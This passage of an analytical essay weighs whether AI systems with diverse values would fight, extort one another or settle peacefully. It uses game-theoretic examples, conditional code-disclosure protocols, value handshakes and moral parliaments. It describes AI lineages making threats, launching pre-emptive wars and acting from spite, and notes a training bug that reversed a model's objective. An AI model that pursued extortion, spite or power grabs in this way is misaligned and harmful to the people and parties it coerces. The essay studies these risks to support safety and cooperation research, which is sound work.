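But that scale is arbitrary. Forethought also matches the views in pairs, at points where they seem to agree about how much is at stake. The unbounded view then carries the most weight, and the ambitious gamble looks much better than the cautious one. So anyone who would give up the hedge because suffering is overwhelmingly important on some plausible view also needs a reason to let that view dominate the others.

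### Good values as a handicap

Extortion can ruin the hedge even if nobody carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that those who hold the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to those who are willing.

In Forethought's model of powerholders, one bodhisattva and one rival would each get half of the distant galaxies. Suppose the rival threatens to create suffering, and the bodhisattva gives up four-fifths of its share to prevent it, leaving itself with 10% of those galaxies. The future then achieves 10% of its possible value instead of 50%, so most of the gain from having a good lineage is lost even though the threatened suffering never happens.

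The good lineage has two disadvantages. It won't make threats, and it is an unusually rewarding target for them because it cares what happens to others. A lineage that only wanted to collect galaxies would be unmoved by a threat to torture strangers.

The problem might get worse over time. Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures among the main risk factors in systems of many AI agents, and extortion could create such a pressure. If lineages that practise extortion gain resources from it, they will have more to build successors with, and a larger share of the next generation will inherit their methods.

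This argument assumes that good values discourage threats. That seems likely if the correct morality includes something like ordinary honesty and respect for others. It is less clear if the correct morality judges actions only by their results, since its followers might threaten a rival whenever they expected the threat to do more good than harm. They would then keep more of their resources, but there would be more threats that could go wrong.

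### Whether threats would be rare, refused or illegal

The simplest reply is that threats of this kind will hardly ever be carried out. DiGiovanni argues on general grounds that s-risks are improbable, because there is no direct evidence of them and most intelligent agents would rather use resources for their own goals than for causing suffering. DiGiovanni also thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. This may be enough to set the danger aside for someone who gives bads no extra weight. But if bads count 100 times as much as goods, carried-out threats would have to take up well under 1% of resources, and nobody can reliably predict that share so precisely.

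There is also very little published research on threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they haven't looked into the subject in any depth, though they consider it important, and that people who do study it are reluctant to publish because learning about it can sometimes make threats more likely. An outsider therefore can't tell whether detailed public scenarios are lacking because threats are implausible or because the people who have worked out such scenarios are withholding them.

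A target might also discourage threats by refusing to give in. If Alice knows that Bob will never give in, she gains nothing by threatening him. Forethought notes that some theories of rational choice leave agents more vulnerable to threats than others. An agent that considers only the decision in front of it will give in whenever that is less bad than the threatened harm. An agent that chooses the general policy that serves it best may still refuse, because a reputation for giving in invites more threats. But refusal works only if threateners learn of the policy and believe it before they commit to carrying out their threats. Otherwise, refusing brings about the harm.

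Better information might not solve this. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* leaves open whether agents that can read each other's source code, or predict each other more accurately, would give the advantage to threateners or to their targets. It also describes a case in which an AI system can predict people perfectly but they can't see into it. The people may then have the advantage, because they can make commitments that the AI can verify, while it can't prove its own commitments to them. They could commit to refusing the AI's demands, or make threats of their own. Other proposals would make threats less harmful rather than prevent them, for instance by giving an AI system a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats towards something harmless.

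Most legal systems also offer some protection by punishing blackmail and allowing contracts signed under duress to be set aside. But they allow many forms of pressure. Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money on the grounds that he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. Forethought points out that no legal system has yet prohibited every value-destroying threat, and takes this as a sign that defining such threats objectively may be very difficult.

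The parties also might not all agree to such a law, and it might not last. A lineage that expected to gain from extortion would want compensation for giving it up, and compensating it would look much like giving in to a threat. The law would also need someone strong enough to enforce it against every lineage. That might be possible if many lineages with different values lived under one government, but it would be much harder if each had its own army.

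Giving all power to one value system would end extortion between lineages, but it wouldn't remove other causes of extreme suffering. DiGiovanni describes several that need only one powerful agent. A cruel dictator could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. An indifferent ruler might run vast numbers of suffering minds as workers, or as part of detailed scientific simulations.

A developer might also come close to giving an AI system good values but get one crucial thing backwards. OpenAI once meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug trained it to produce as much of that text as it could. If the same mistake happened in a system that cared about suffering and ruled alone, nobody could correct it.

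Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend a serious effort to prevent value-destroying threats, even if it requires considerable sacrifice. They don't conclude from the danger of such threats that power should be concentrated.

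## The case that capable AI systems would settle peacefully

Giving AI systems different values as a hedge would have little downside if the systems rarely went to war or carried out threats. Optimists expect them to settle peacefully because fighting is wasteful and because AI systems may have ways of reaching agreement that states lack.

History gives the first part of this argument some support. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein starts by observing that most conflicts do not end in war. The forum essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* goes further, arguing from examples in nature that power-seeking agents with different goals overwhelmingly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring each other, and that people and AI systems should be no exception.

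Most disputes end peacefully, but that is little comfort if a single war could destroy a civilisation. Goldstein concludes that war between AI and humanity is relatively likely, because the two sides may lack two things that usually keep the peace: agreement about who would win, and trust that the other side will keep a deal. Some of Goldstein's reasons are weaker for two AI lineages. For example, people and AI systems might struggle to agree on limits to a war, because AI systems may have no cities or civilians that we could spare in return for ours. Two AI lineages would both have data centres, which each could agree to spare.

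Optimists also argue that AI systems could have new ways to reach agreement. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes two, though it argues that they may not be enough. AI systems could let their rivals inspect copies of them, which would address private information, and they could jointly build a successor to carry out a treaty, which would address the inability to commit.

### Gambling that a rival is weak

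Suppose again that lineages A and B contest hardware worth 100, and that each would lose 15 by going to war, whoever wins. A doesn't know how strong B is. There is a 30% chance that B is strong and would win a war 70% of the time. Otherwise B is weak and would win 40% of the time. A strong B expects 70 − 15 = 55 from war and will refuse any smaller share, while a weak B expects 25. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

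| A offers B | If B is weak (70% chance) | If B is strong (30% chance) | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A keeps 45 | A keeps 45 | 45 |
| 25 | A keeps 75 | War, from which A expects 15 | 57 |

The high offer always prevents war, but the low offer is better for A on average, so A rationally accepts a 30% chance of war. If war follows, A will regret the low offer, because it could have kept 45 and now expects only 15. In this example, A should make the low offer whenever it thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong.

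B could tell A that it is strong. But a weak B would say the same, because if A believed it, B's share would rise from 25 to 55. Fearon shows that A would therefore learn nothing from the announcement. States can make such claims more convincing by doing something a weaker state would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops. But these signals are often convincing because they make war more likely, so they can start a war that neither side wants.

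The gamble becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive. If each side lost 50 in a war instead of 15, a strong B would accept 20 and a weak B would accept nothing. The safe offer would then leave A with 80, while the risky one would leave it with 64 on average, so A would make the safe offer and avoid war. This is a good reason to expect capable AI systems to avoid the most destructive wars. A lineage whose rival is far stronger has less protection because, as Goldstein notes, the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power becomes extreme.

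Inspection could remove A's need to gamble on B's strength. If B let A examine its forces, or a copy of itself, A would offer 55 to a strong B and 25 to a weak one. There would be no war, A's average would rise from 57 to 66, and B would be no worse off.

A weak lineage would rather avoid inspection, but refusing might give it away. If strong lineages always agree to inspection, a rival can treat refusal as a sign of weakness. The same reasoning works with many levels of strength: the strongest lineages reveal themselves first, then the next strongest have nothing to gain from secrecy, and so on down to the weakest. Economists call this "unravelling". When it works, every lineage's strength becomes known simply because lineages are able to prove it.

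### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

Even a strong party sometimes has good reason to refuse inspection. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they made no real concessions. The Japanese had better intelligence about both armies, and their chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan might have got a better offer by convincing the Russians of this. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan.

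*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses a similar problem. Suppose B has a weak point in one of two data centres, and any inspection that measured B's strength would also reveal which one. To use invented numbers, A would gain 10 and B would lose 40 if A attacked the right data centre, but A would lose 12 if it attacked the wrong one. A won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 1 on average. After an inspection, A would know which data centre to attack.

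A strong B would then be better off fighting than allowing the inspection. A would give up at most 85 to avoid a war with a strong B, and the attack on the weak point would reduce B's 85 to 45. B expects 55 from war, so it refuses the inspection. A can no longer assume that a lineage that refuses is weak, so it must gamble again.

The solution that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose is conditional disclosure, in which B reveals its secrets only if A has already bound itself not to exploit them. They suggest a way for AI systems to do this:

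1. Each system puts a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies cannot act on the outside world.
2. The copies read each other's full code, including private information and commitments.
3. They report back what each system has committed to do, along with any information that the commitments allow them to share.
4. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

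A could then learn that B is strong, and offer it 55, without learning where to attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this kind of commitment can support any efficient outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. An outcome is efficient if no party can do better without another doing worse. Each party commits to share its information and carry out the deal if all the others have made the matching commitment. If one party has not, the others share nothing with it and punish it. No party gains by breaking away alone, so the arrangement is an equilibrium.

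They also show how computer programs could do this. Two programs that each simulate the other before acting might go on simulating forever. To prevent this, each program has a small chance at every step of cooperating without running the simulation. A cheat can sometimes take advantage of this, but if the chance is 1%, cheating gains at most about 2% of the highest payoff available.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe all this as an ideal that no AI system or human institution could yet meet. Each party would have to prove that the code it shared really controlled its behaviour. Systems trained separately by two developers might be unable to recognise commitments hidden in each other's neural networks. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. The proof therefore shows that secrets need not cause war between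 sufficiently transparent systems, but it does not show that systems will become that transparent.

### When one side is gaining power

The inability to commit can cause war even if neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B are in dispute over hardware that will produce 100 a year for two years, and the winner of a war would keep all the hardware's output from then on. B would win a war now 70% of the time, but A is building a better successor that will cut B's chance to 10% by next year. Fighting would still destroy 15 of each side's resources.

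If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125. If it waits, it will be so weak next year that it would rather accept nothing than fight. It can therefore get at most 100 by waiting, which is all of this year's output, so it attacks.

Both sides would have preferred to war a peaceful split that gave B 140 and A 60 over the two years, because A expects only 45 from war. But even if B took all of this year's output, it would still need A to leave it 40 next year, and nothing would force A to do so. Fearon explains that the declining side in such cases attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear being attacked.

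Goldstein thinks AI could make such shifts in power unusually large and sudden. Models sometimes gain abilities abruptly as developers train them with more data and computing power, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. Compromising over a rival's right to improve itself would also be hard, since even a limited right would make the rival stronger. Goldstein is writing about AI and humanity, but two lineages that improved at different speeds would have the same problem.

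A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a stable peace. Suppose A and B are equally strong and are dividing something worth 100, but either would win it 70% of the time by attacking by surprise. After losing 15 in the fighting, each expects 70 − 15 = 55 from such an attack, and no division of 100 can give both 55. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't restrain them, because the one who is shot would be dead and unable to retaliate.

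Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often been enough to cause war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons. AI lineages with new weapons would have no such history of peace to reassure them. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that states racing to build superintelligence face a significant risk of pre-emptive war, especially because of commitment problems.

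One remedy is for the rising side to limit its own growth. If A kept its chance of winning next year below 60%, B could count on more than 25 that year. Together with this year's 100, that would be better for B than attacking now. A would gain too, since it could expect about 75 next year instead of 45 from war. Fearon thinks European powers did something similar when they compensated their rivals after gaining territory. Goldstein also recommends capping AI capabilities to reduce the risk of war with humanity.

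### Promises that depend on other promises

A could instead keep growing and bind itself to give B a fair share next year. That promise would be enough in this case, but sometimes a promise by one side just lets the other take advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players are both better off if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so if one commits to cooperate, the other still defects.

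Conditional commitments solve this problem by making each party's promise depend on what the other has promised. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple choosing lawyers. Tough lawyers always fight, while flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching to a tough one, because the other's lawyer would then fight too.

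Such promises can also contradict each other. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each commitment respond to the other party's commitment rather than to the resulting action. Each shop's advertisement would respond to the wording of its competitor's advertisement, and would have to name a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might publish.

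Kalai and colleagues prove that two players with a suitable set of conditional commitments can make any feasible outcome stable if it gives each of them at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Game theorists call results of this kind "folk theorems". Older versions relied on repeated dealings, in which players could punish a cheat in the next round. Their result needs only one encounter, which matters when a party that is betrayed once may not survive.

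Their method also works for prizes that can't be divided, because the parties can hold a lottery without a referee. Each secretly picks a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. As long as one party picks at random, the other can't influence the result. Both commit to the lottery beforehand, so the loser can't go to war over the result.

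The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. So does *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), which shows that parties can also reach better outcomes by committing to pay each other, or to destroy some of their own gains, depending on how they act. That paper leaves open whether the result holds when the parties have private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton's result fills part of this gap, for parties that can prove what they know.

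A more serious limitation is that the theorem allows many outcomes. An 80–20 split can be just as stable as an even one, and each side will prefer a different deal. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the parties would need a lot of coordination, though talking beforehand would help. If each side first binds itself to its favourite deal, their commitments may be incompatible. Clifton points out that better tools for commitment and disclosure do not prevent this.

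A peaceful outcome could still be very bad. A lineage with good values may be able to guarantee itself almost nothing against an opponent willing to create suffering, so the theorem's conditions allow deals obtained by extortion.

AI systems that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, warn that some abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce. Clifton adds that a modest improvement in credibility could make matters worse by encouraging parties to commit to threats more often. The danger may therefore increase as systems get better at making commitments, even if perfect commitment would bring peace.

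### Building a common successor

A value handshake is a settlement in which AI systems jointly build a successor that pursues an agreed mix of their values. In the example of the rising power, A and B could give all their hardware to a successor that spent 70% of its output on B's goals and 30% on A's. Over two years, B would get the equivalent of 140 and A the equivalent of 60, which matches the peaceful split they couldn't otherwise guarantee. Although A had been about to overtake B, it couldn't demand more later because it would have no separate power.

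In the strongest version of the view that very capable AI systems would merge, they do so because each values a reliable share of the future more than a damaging fight for all of it. This doesn't require them to discover the same morality or stop caring about different things.

The handover is the dangerous part. Each lineage has to check that the successor will respect its values, and that the other has not hidden weapons or a spare copy of itself. If B gives up its hardware first, A might seize everything before the successor is ready. They could hand over their power in small steps, but only if no step gave either of them a chance to win outright. A value handshake therefore improves on a promise that A would have to keep for years, because both parties have to keep their word only during the handover. They still need some way to trust each other until it is complete.

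### Able to fight before able to verify

Clifton gives three reasons why private information or broken promises might still lead AI systems to fight. The first is that early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they could design a complete successor or understand how a rival worked. They would then be little better than human leaders at solving these problems.

This seems the most serious of the three reasons, because a system can attack a rival without understanding it well enough to trust it. Exchanging code might not help much at this stage. Goldstein points out that AI systems are hard to interpret and that there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. Two lineages could therefore share all their information and still disagree about which was stronger.

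Clifton's second reason is that transparency takes time. A lineage might have to delay its next generation to make it easier for others to inspect, and so fall behind a rival that did not wait. Both might prefer that everyone be transparent, but neither would want to slow down first. The delay could even cause the kind of power shift that makes a preventive attack worthwhile.

The third reason is that some facts may be too complicated to disclose. Clifton imagines vast AI civilisations in the far future whose willingness to fight depends on so many details that others could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations. This is less worrying, because a deal doesn't require perfect knowledge. Suppose two equally strong lineages contested resources worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whether or not it won. Each could overestimate its own chance of winning by almost 15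 percentage points, and both would still prefer some split to war. More destructive wars would leave room for larger mistakes.

The optimists are therefore right that secrets and shifting power need not lead to war, even between AI systems with very different values. Their case is strongest for mature systems that can inspect each other thoroughly and build successors they both trust, and weakest for the period when AI systems first become powerful enough to fight. It also assumes that the parties dislike war, so it is less reassuring if some of them want conflict.

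Developers could make that early period safer by designing their systems to read each other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems could do this unless their developers deliberately coordinated. Rival companies or governments might therefore have to start cooperating well before their AI systems were powerful enough to need a treaty.

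## The case for one settlement that contains many values

Diversity among AI systems hedges against moral error by giving more than one set of values some influence over the future. A single system or binding agreement could do that too, so the hedge might not require several AI lineages that each have an army.

A settlement that contains many values could take two forms. Several developers could build a joint AI system that serves all of them in agreed proportions. Or one AI system could contain a moral parliament, in which delegates for different moral views bargain or vote on what the system does. Developers could also combine the two by each appointing some of the delegates. People would settle the terms before any AI system was powerful enough to fight, whereas in a value handshake the AI systems negotiate the terms themselves.

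### Why aligned systems can fail to agree

Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to argue for settling the terms early. The American and Soviet governments would both have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Torges thinks even superintelligent leaders might have done the same, because two of the obstacles to agreement have little to do with intelligence.

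One obstacle to a settlement is that several deals are usually reasonable. Suppose one AI system offers another a share of some territory, and the other must accept or fight. If the first wants the division that produces the greatest total benefit and the second wants an equal division, the second may refuse the offer, even if that means war, because a system that accepts every offer is easy to exploit.

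The other obstacle is that the systems may start with different assumptions about each other. One system might make a threat expecting its rival to believe it, while the rival assumes it is a bluff. No rule of rationality determines the right starting assumptions, and in machine learning they may depend on chance details of training.

Both problems are more likely when developers train their systems separately, because a system learns to deal with the partners it meets in training. Torges compares this to how people from different cultures play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers were usually between 42% and 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies.

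More capable successors would also have to bargain over a common rule for choosing between deals, because every rule favours someone. Torges accepts that reasonable systems might reach a shared principle through argument, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

### Why developers might do better

Developers may find it easier to agree because they can hardly tell which arrangement would best serve their values decades from now, but they can see that a catastrophic war would be bad. People also tend to care more about avoiding losses than about making equal gains, which makes them more willing to settle.

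This advantage shrinks once developers can see who would gain from each arrangement. Torges compares developers in that position to two friends who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. As an invented example, suppose two developers each favour a different design for a joint system. Each gets 3 if both adopt its favourite, 2 if both adopt the other's, and nothing if they choose different designs.

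If one developer chooses first, the other will follow, because 2 is better than nothing. If they choose at the same time, they may fail to match. In one equilibrium, each picks its own design 60% of the time, and they fail to match 52% of the time. Each then expects only 1.2, less than the 2 it would get if both used the other's design. If they play repeatedly, each may hold out for a few rounds, hoping the other will give in.

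A close race between developers resembles the simultaneous choice, and successive model releases resemble repeated play. Agreement is therefore nearly certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, but that developer may not need a deal.

Developers who want to coordinate can build one joint system, or keep separate systems and make them compatible, for example by giving them the same guidelines for high-stakes bargaining. Torges prefers a joint system because it leaves no separate AI systems to bargain with each other. It is also harder to back out of, and it ends the race between the developers who join.

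Torges expects compatible systems to be easier to arrange than a joint project. An agreement on compatibility is largely self-enforcing, because a developer that breaks it risks a conflict that would hurt both sides. A joint project needs shared management, and the effort required grows faster as more developers join. Torges knows of no case in which organisations merged to solve a coordination problem, although countries have pooled resources for other reasons, such as to build the particle physics laboratory CERN.

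AI developers that cooperate in 2026 still have separate systems. In September, Nvidia and five AI developers joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which each company monitors and audits its own models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that the accord can reduce risk but barely changes how much each laboratory gains by speeding up.

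### Delegates for different moral views

The moral parliament began as a way for one person to make decisions when unsure which moral theory is correct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and then vote.

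In their example, Kira is choosing dinner and divides her confidence between four views. The table shows what each view permits if she has 100 delegates.

| View | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Yes | No | No |
| The welfare of people and vertebrates matters | 30 | No | Yes | No |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | No | No | Yes |
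| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |

If Kira followed the view she finds most likely, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This is their judgement of how the bargaining would go, since the example doesn't specify how much the choice matters under each view.

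One recommended rule is proportional chances voting, under which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. A majority then has a reason to offer the minority a compromise, because the minority's option might otherwise win.

A parliament also limits the influence of extreme views. If a view implies that the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good, it still gets no extra delegates. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls this principle "Proportional Say" and notes that any voting system based on it must give up some desirable property.

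For example, two-thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A parliament that makes decisions one at a time can then end up with a series of choices that every delegate thinks is worse than some other series. Newberry and Ord explain that deciding everything at once would avoid this, but would be impossibly complicated.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes how a powerful AI system could simulate such a parliament to decide what to do, but warns that this would not guarantee good behaviour. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a version in which language models write, amend and score answers to moral questions, but they tested only the scoring, which involved no bargaining. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples with human scores, then asked them to score 20 more answers. The models' error was 57.3% lower than when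 they gave a single score without examples, though the examples alone may explain much of that improvement.

### Agreeing on the shares

Whichever form the settlement takes, the parties must first agree on how much weight to give each set of values, and they may fail to do so. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests making this agreement while nobody knows who would win without one.

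Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. Sharing equally would give each of them 5,000. Even a country with a 90% chance of winning should accept an equal split, because its gamble is worth about 4,000. If its chance were above about 92%, it would insist on more than half.

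A party with linear values has much less reason to accept an equal split. It values an even gamble at the average of 10,000 and 1, or 5,000.5 units, so it would refuse the split unless the race itself caused losses. This supports Torges's view that people should reach an agreement before they hand the bargaining over to AI systems, which may be more likely to have linear values.

People who settle early may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold them for trivial sums. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can sign away, or making temporary agreements. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, allowed for a review after 30 years. But if the parties expect to renegotiate, each may race to be stronger by then.

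Even parties that agree on equal weights may not want to keep them fixed. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An equal split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

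Critch and Russell prove that when people's beliefs differ, getting the most for everyone generally means giving more weight over time to those who predict better. In their example, Alice and the other party start with equal weights, and seeing a red cake shifts the weights to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Both welcome this arrangement beforehand, but it could defeat the purpose of including many values as a hedge, because a party with good values and poor predictions might lose nearly all its influence. A guaranteed minimum share would prevent that, though the parties would give up some of the benefit of betting on their different beliefs.

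The parties may also lie about what they want in order to get more of it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) propose a system that first watches people work for their own benefit to learn what they value, and then helps them. They show that this work reveals people's true preferences if people earn enough of the total benefit through it. That condition would be harder to meet if AI systems produced nearly everything.

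### Relying on one system

A serious fault in a joint system would harm every set of values at once, and so would someone seizing control of it. In the earlier example, five independent lineages had a 67% chance of including at least one with good values. If those five sets of values shared a system with a 10% chance of a fault that ruined everything, the chance of a good result would fall to about 61%. Avoiding war might justify that drop, but the risk of such a fault could be much higher than 10%.

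*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that a parliament of several overlapping delegates would be harder to manipulate than a system with a single moral theory. The overlap helps if one delegate is faulty, but it helps less if all the delegates run on the same faulty model.

Forethought discusses a similar danger with a jointly built military force that would hold great powers to their agreement. Any force strong enough to do so would be enormously valuable to capture. Forethought hopes AI systems could run it safely, because both sides would help design them and could in principle check their motives and make them tamper-proof.

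The settlement must also survive when the system builds its successors. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the term "heritable purpose" for a goal that a system's descendants continue to serve, as subsidiaries should continue to serve their parent company's mission. If each generation of a joint system slightly favoured the same party, the settlement could gradually fail without anyone openly breaking it.

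### Protecting what a minority values

Forethought warns that a majority might ban things that matter little to it but a great deal to a minority. MacAskill gives the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit, although someone who cares only about pleasure might consider them among the best things they could buy.

Proportional chances voting would give the minority some bargaining power, but Newberry and Ord don't want the parliament to actually hold the lottery, because an option that almost everyone rejects could win. They suggest that the delegates should believe there will be a lottery, but that the option with the most votes should win. Capable AI delegates might see through this, and a majority that did would no longer have to compromise.

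Giving each view its own resources would protect minorities better than giving it votes, because a minority could spend its share on what it valued without winning a vote. In Plant (2022), *Wheeling and dealing*, each moral theory gets resources in proportion to how likely it seems to be true, and the theories then bargain over how to use them.

Some bans would still be necessary, since nobody should be free to use their share to build weapons or create suffering to threaten others. But a majority could use the power to impose these bans to forbid something harmless that it found repugnant. The settlement would therefore need a narrow definition of forbidden harms, which might be as hard to agree on as a law against threats.

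### Powers outside the settlement

Torges points out that a joint system prevents conflict between developers only if they all take part. One response is to make the joint project so good that nobody can gain by competing with it. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one and giving the merged laboratory enough money, talent and computing power to remain the best in the world. Neither country would then have to worry that the other was secretly building something better.

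The two countries' shared laboratory would produce one basic model and adapt it to each country's values. Each country would get roughly half of the computing power needed to run the models. This could end the race between them, but each would still have its own powerful AI system. The two systems might fail to reach agreements, although their common origin could make them more compatible.

Other countries and companies would remain outside the joint laboratory. It could offer them a share to discourage them from competing, but each new member would make the shares harder to negotiate. If it excluded them, they might strike first, as the rivals of any single rising power might.

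### What a share preserves and what it loses

A successful settlement preserves part of the hedge by guaranteeing each set of values a share of resources. If the holders of five views had equal shares and one view was correct, its holders would control a fifth of the resources. They could also trade with the other groups, and might get most of what they wanted without fighting if those groups were easy to satisfy.

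A single settlement might not preserve the independent development of values. It can give shares only to views that people already know about when they make it, or that they later choose to admit. *Outline of “Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor”* (Nguyen and Bailey, 2025) argues that a society is more likely to find the correct moral outcome if its members have different moral temperaments, such as the fighter for justice and the kind, empathetic person. A parliament could have a delegate for each of these temperaments and still lack one that nobody has yet developed.

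Separate societies would also let people compare the results of living by different values, a benefit Forethought sees in having even two alternative systems. R Street Institute's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* calls a single all-purpose morality for AI the biggest danger and recommends as much diversity among models as possible. A parliament avoids imposing one moral theory, but its delegates might still lose their independence if they all reflected inside the same system and heard the same arguments.

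A settlement could reduce this loss by letting people's changing views alter what the system does. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public website on which AI agents deliberate for human users. The agents have no views of their own, and the designers see a basic design question in how the collective result should change when users change their minds. People could then keep developing their moral views, as long as the AI system didn't shape everyone's opinions in the same way.

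The settlement could also give groups separate territories where they could live by their own values and raise their own children but could not build weapons. This would preserve more independence than a parliament inside one machine. But the groups would need a common authority strong enough to enforce the ban on weapons, and that authority would again be a single point of failure.

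## Do wider differences in values make conflict more likely?

It is at best half true that lineages with more distant values are more likely to fight. Some kinds of similarity make peace easier, but others give both sides a reason to compete for the same thing. Closely related human populations have gone to war with each other more often than distantly related ones. Choosing lineages that differ only a little may therefore not make the diversity hedge safer, and such lineages would also be more likely to share the same moral mistake.

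### Caring about what a rival does

The argument for the assumption depends on how much the winner would lose by fighting. An AI system indifferent to people would give up no more for peace with them than it would lose by getting rid of them. One that shared some of their values would also lose something it cared about if they died, so it would accept worse terms to avoid a war.

Suppose again that lineages A and B are evenly matched, that they contest hardware worth 100, and that each would lose 15 by fighting. Let each count a unit in the other's hands as worth $s$ units in its own. War leaves each expecting 35 for itself and 35 for the other, which it values at $35(1+s)$. A peaceful share of $x$ is worth $x+s(100-x)$. Each therefore accepts any share of at least

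$$x=\frac{35-65s}{1-s}$$

and the bargaining range has a width of $30(1+s)/(1-s)$.

| Value of a unit in the other's hands ($s$) | Shares for A that neither side would fight to avoid | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 to 95 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 27.5 to 72.5 | 45 |
| 0 | 35 to 65 | 30 |
| −0.2 | 40 to 60 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 45 to 55 | 10 |
| −1 | 50 only | 0 |

A wider range leaves more room for error. In the original example, each lineage can safely overestimate its chance of winning by up to 15 percentage points. That margin grows to 45 points if $s$ is 0.5 and shrinks to 5 if $s$ is −0.5.

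Overlapping values therefore make peace more likely, as long as each side values what the other would do with the resources. Symmetric aims alone don't help. If two lineages each want to fill the world with copies of themselves, neither values the other's copies, so $s$ is 0.

### Preferences that favour fighting

Negative values of $s$ describe spite. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. A spiteful lineage might want to harm everyone, only those who had wronged it, or only members of a particular group. War is less bad for such a lineage, because its rival's losses partly make up for its own.

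Spite is one of several conflict-seeking preferences, which make their holders less averse to fighting. In the extreme case, A would care only about making B as badly off as possible, so it would reject any split that left B more than the 35 B expects from war. B would reject anything less than 35, so they would have nothing to bargain about. Clifton considers such pure cases quite unlikely. Milder spite still matters because it narrows the range of splits both sides would accept, which makes secrets, unreliable promises and mistakes more likely to lead to war.

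An unforgiving lineage would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. If A insists on 60 and B insists on an even split, they will fight as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to commit.

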